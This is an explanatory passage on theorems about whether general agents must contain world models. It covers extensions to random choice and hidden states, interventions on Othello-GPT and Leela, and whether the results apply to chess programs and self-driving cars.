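A table is no longer practical if the agent has to handle every possible goal. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), the number of goals of depth n grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^(nSA), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With two states, two actions and a depth of 2, this is already 2^256, or about 10^77. An agent that can pursue all of them must compress its answers, and an obvious way to do so is to combine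 a transition model with a planning procedure. A truly general agent therefore very plausibly has such a model, but the theorem does not rule out other ways to compress the answers.

Richens and colleagues also question the use of interventions to show that a network has a world model. They think that expecting a network to adapt its behaviour when researchers edit its representations comes close to assuming that it has such a model. But the researchers test whether the network adapts, and the test can fail. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the edited board, while attempts to edit Leela's representation of future moves produced no predictable new move. A successful edit also provides evidence that the network uses the representation, which the theorem cannot do.

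### Changed rules, hidden states and random choices

The 2025 theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem about changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model, which includes information about what causes what.

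This takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. In the earlier example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. As long as the two always occur together, a program can predict both without information about which causes the other. If the bulb burns out, the program needs that information to infer that the brakes should still work. The 2024 theorem is therefore closer to the harder version of premise 3, in which the program has to cope with a change to the domain. But the theorem applies only to agents that do cope with such changes, and the Breakout program did not.

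Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. The limit on the error is also looser, at about 0.19 instead of 0.11 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts.

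He also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that do not choose at random. In the door example, the tester could offer a choice between one opening and several failures in a row. The chance of one opening is 0.3, the chance of three failures is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance of four failures is 0.7⁴ = 0.240. The best robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From these two choices, the tester can infer that the door's chance of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

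The extension to partial observability is more surprising, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after choosing a bet, the agent can move at random. The goals have no time limit, so the agent will eventually reach the required state often enough, even if it doesn't recognise that state. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed, so it could have an accurate transition model without knowing which state it is in.

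The extension depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, the best agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. A car cannot keep trying until it succeeds, so the extension does not establish that it must keep track of a child hidden from view.

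### Whether the theorems apply to chess and driving

The 2025 theorem does not cover an ordinary chess program, even though chess has finitely many positions and both players can see the board. The program has only one goal, to win or at least draw, so a tester cannot ask it to bet on how often a knight will reach e5. The perfect table for tic-tac-toe also serves a single goal over many moves, and it has no transition model.

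Captures are another obstacle because they can't be undone, and the proof relies on trying the same transition repeatedly. One could get around this by treating the start of a new game as an available action. Every position that can arise in play would then be reachable again, though possibly only after a very large number of games.

The theorem is harder to apply to the opponent, whose reply is the only uncertain part of the environment. If the program always faced one opponent with fixed habits, the recovered model would describe those habits. If it faced a variety of opponents, or one who learns, the probabilities of the replies would change and the theorem would no longer apply. A minimax program doesn't need these probabilities, because it assumes the best reply. A chess program that could follow any instruction about the board would be a better candidate for the theorem, but winning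 games does not require that ability.

A car that can drive to any address comes closer to meeting the main theorem's conditions, because it has many goals and can usually return to where it started. But driving to a single address is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem sets no useful limit on the error. The taxi-route networks, whose routes implied an impossible map, suggest that such trips may not require an accurate one. A delivery round with five stops has depth 5, but the limit on the error at that depth is still 0.37.

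Real roads also violate several of the assumptions. Traffic and roadworks change the transition probabilities, a serious crash cannot be undone, and much of the state is hidden. The theorem's goals involve reaching states, now or later. They don't cover requirements that must hold throughout a journey, including the most important one in driving, which is never to hit anyone.

Still, a car's choice of route can reveal a probability in much the same way as the bets do. Suppose that one route crosses a drawbridge and takes 10 minutes if the bridge is down and 30 if it is up, while another always takes 15. The bridge route has the shorter average time if

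10(1 − P) + 30P < 15,

where P is the chance that the bridge is up, so a car that minimises its average travel time chooses the bridge only if P is below 0.25. A program could make this choice by storing the average time of each route, without representing the bridge. If it also chose well for thousands of other journeys that include the bridge, and adjusted all of them after a change in the bridge's timetable, separate averages would be a much less likely explanation.
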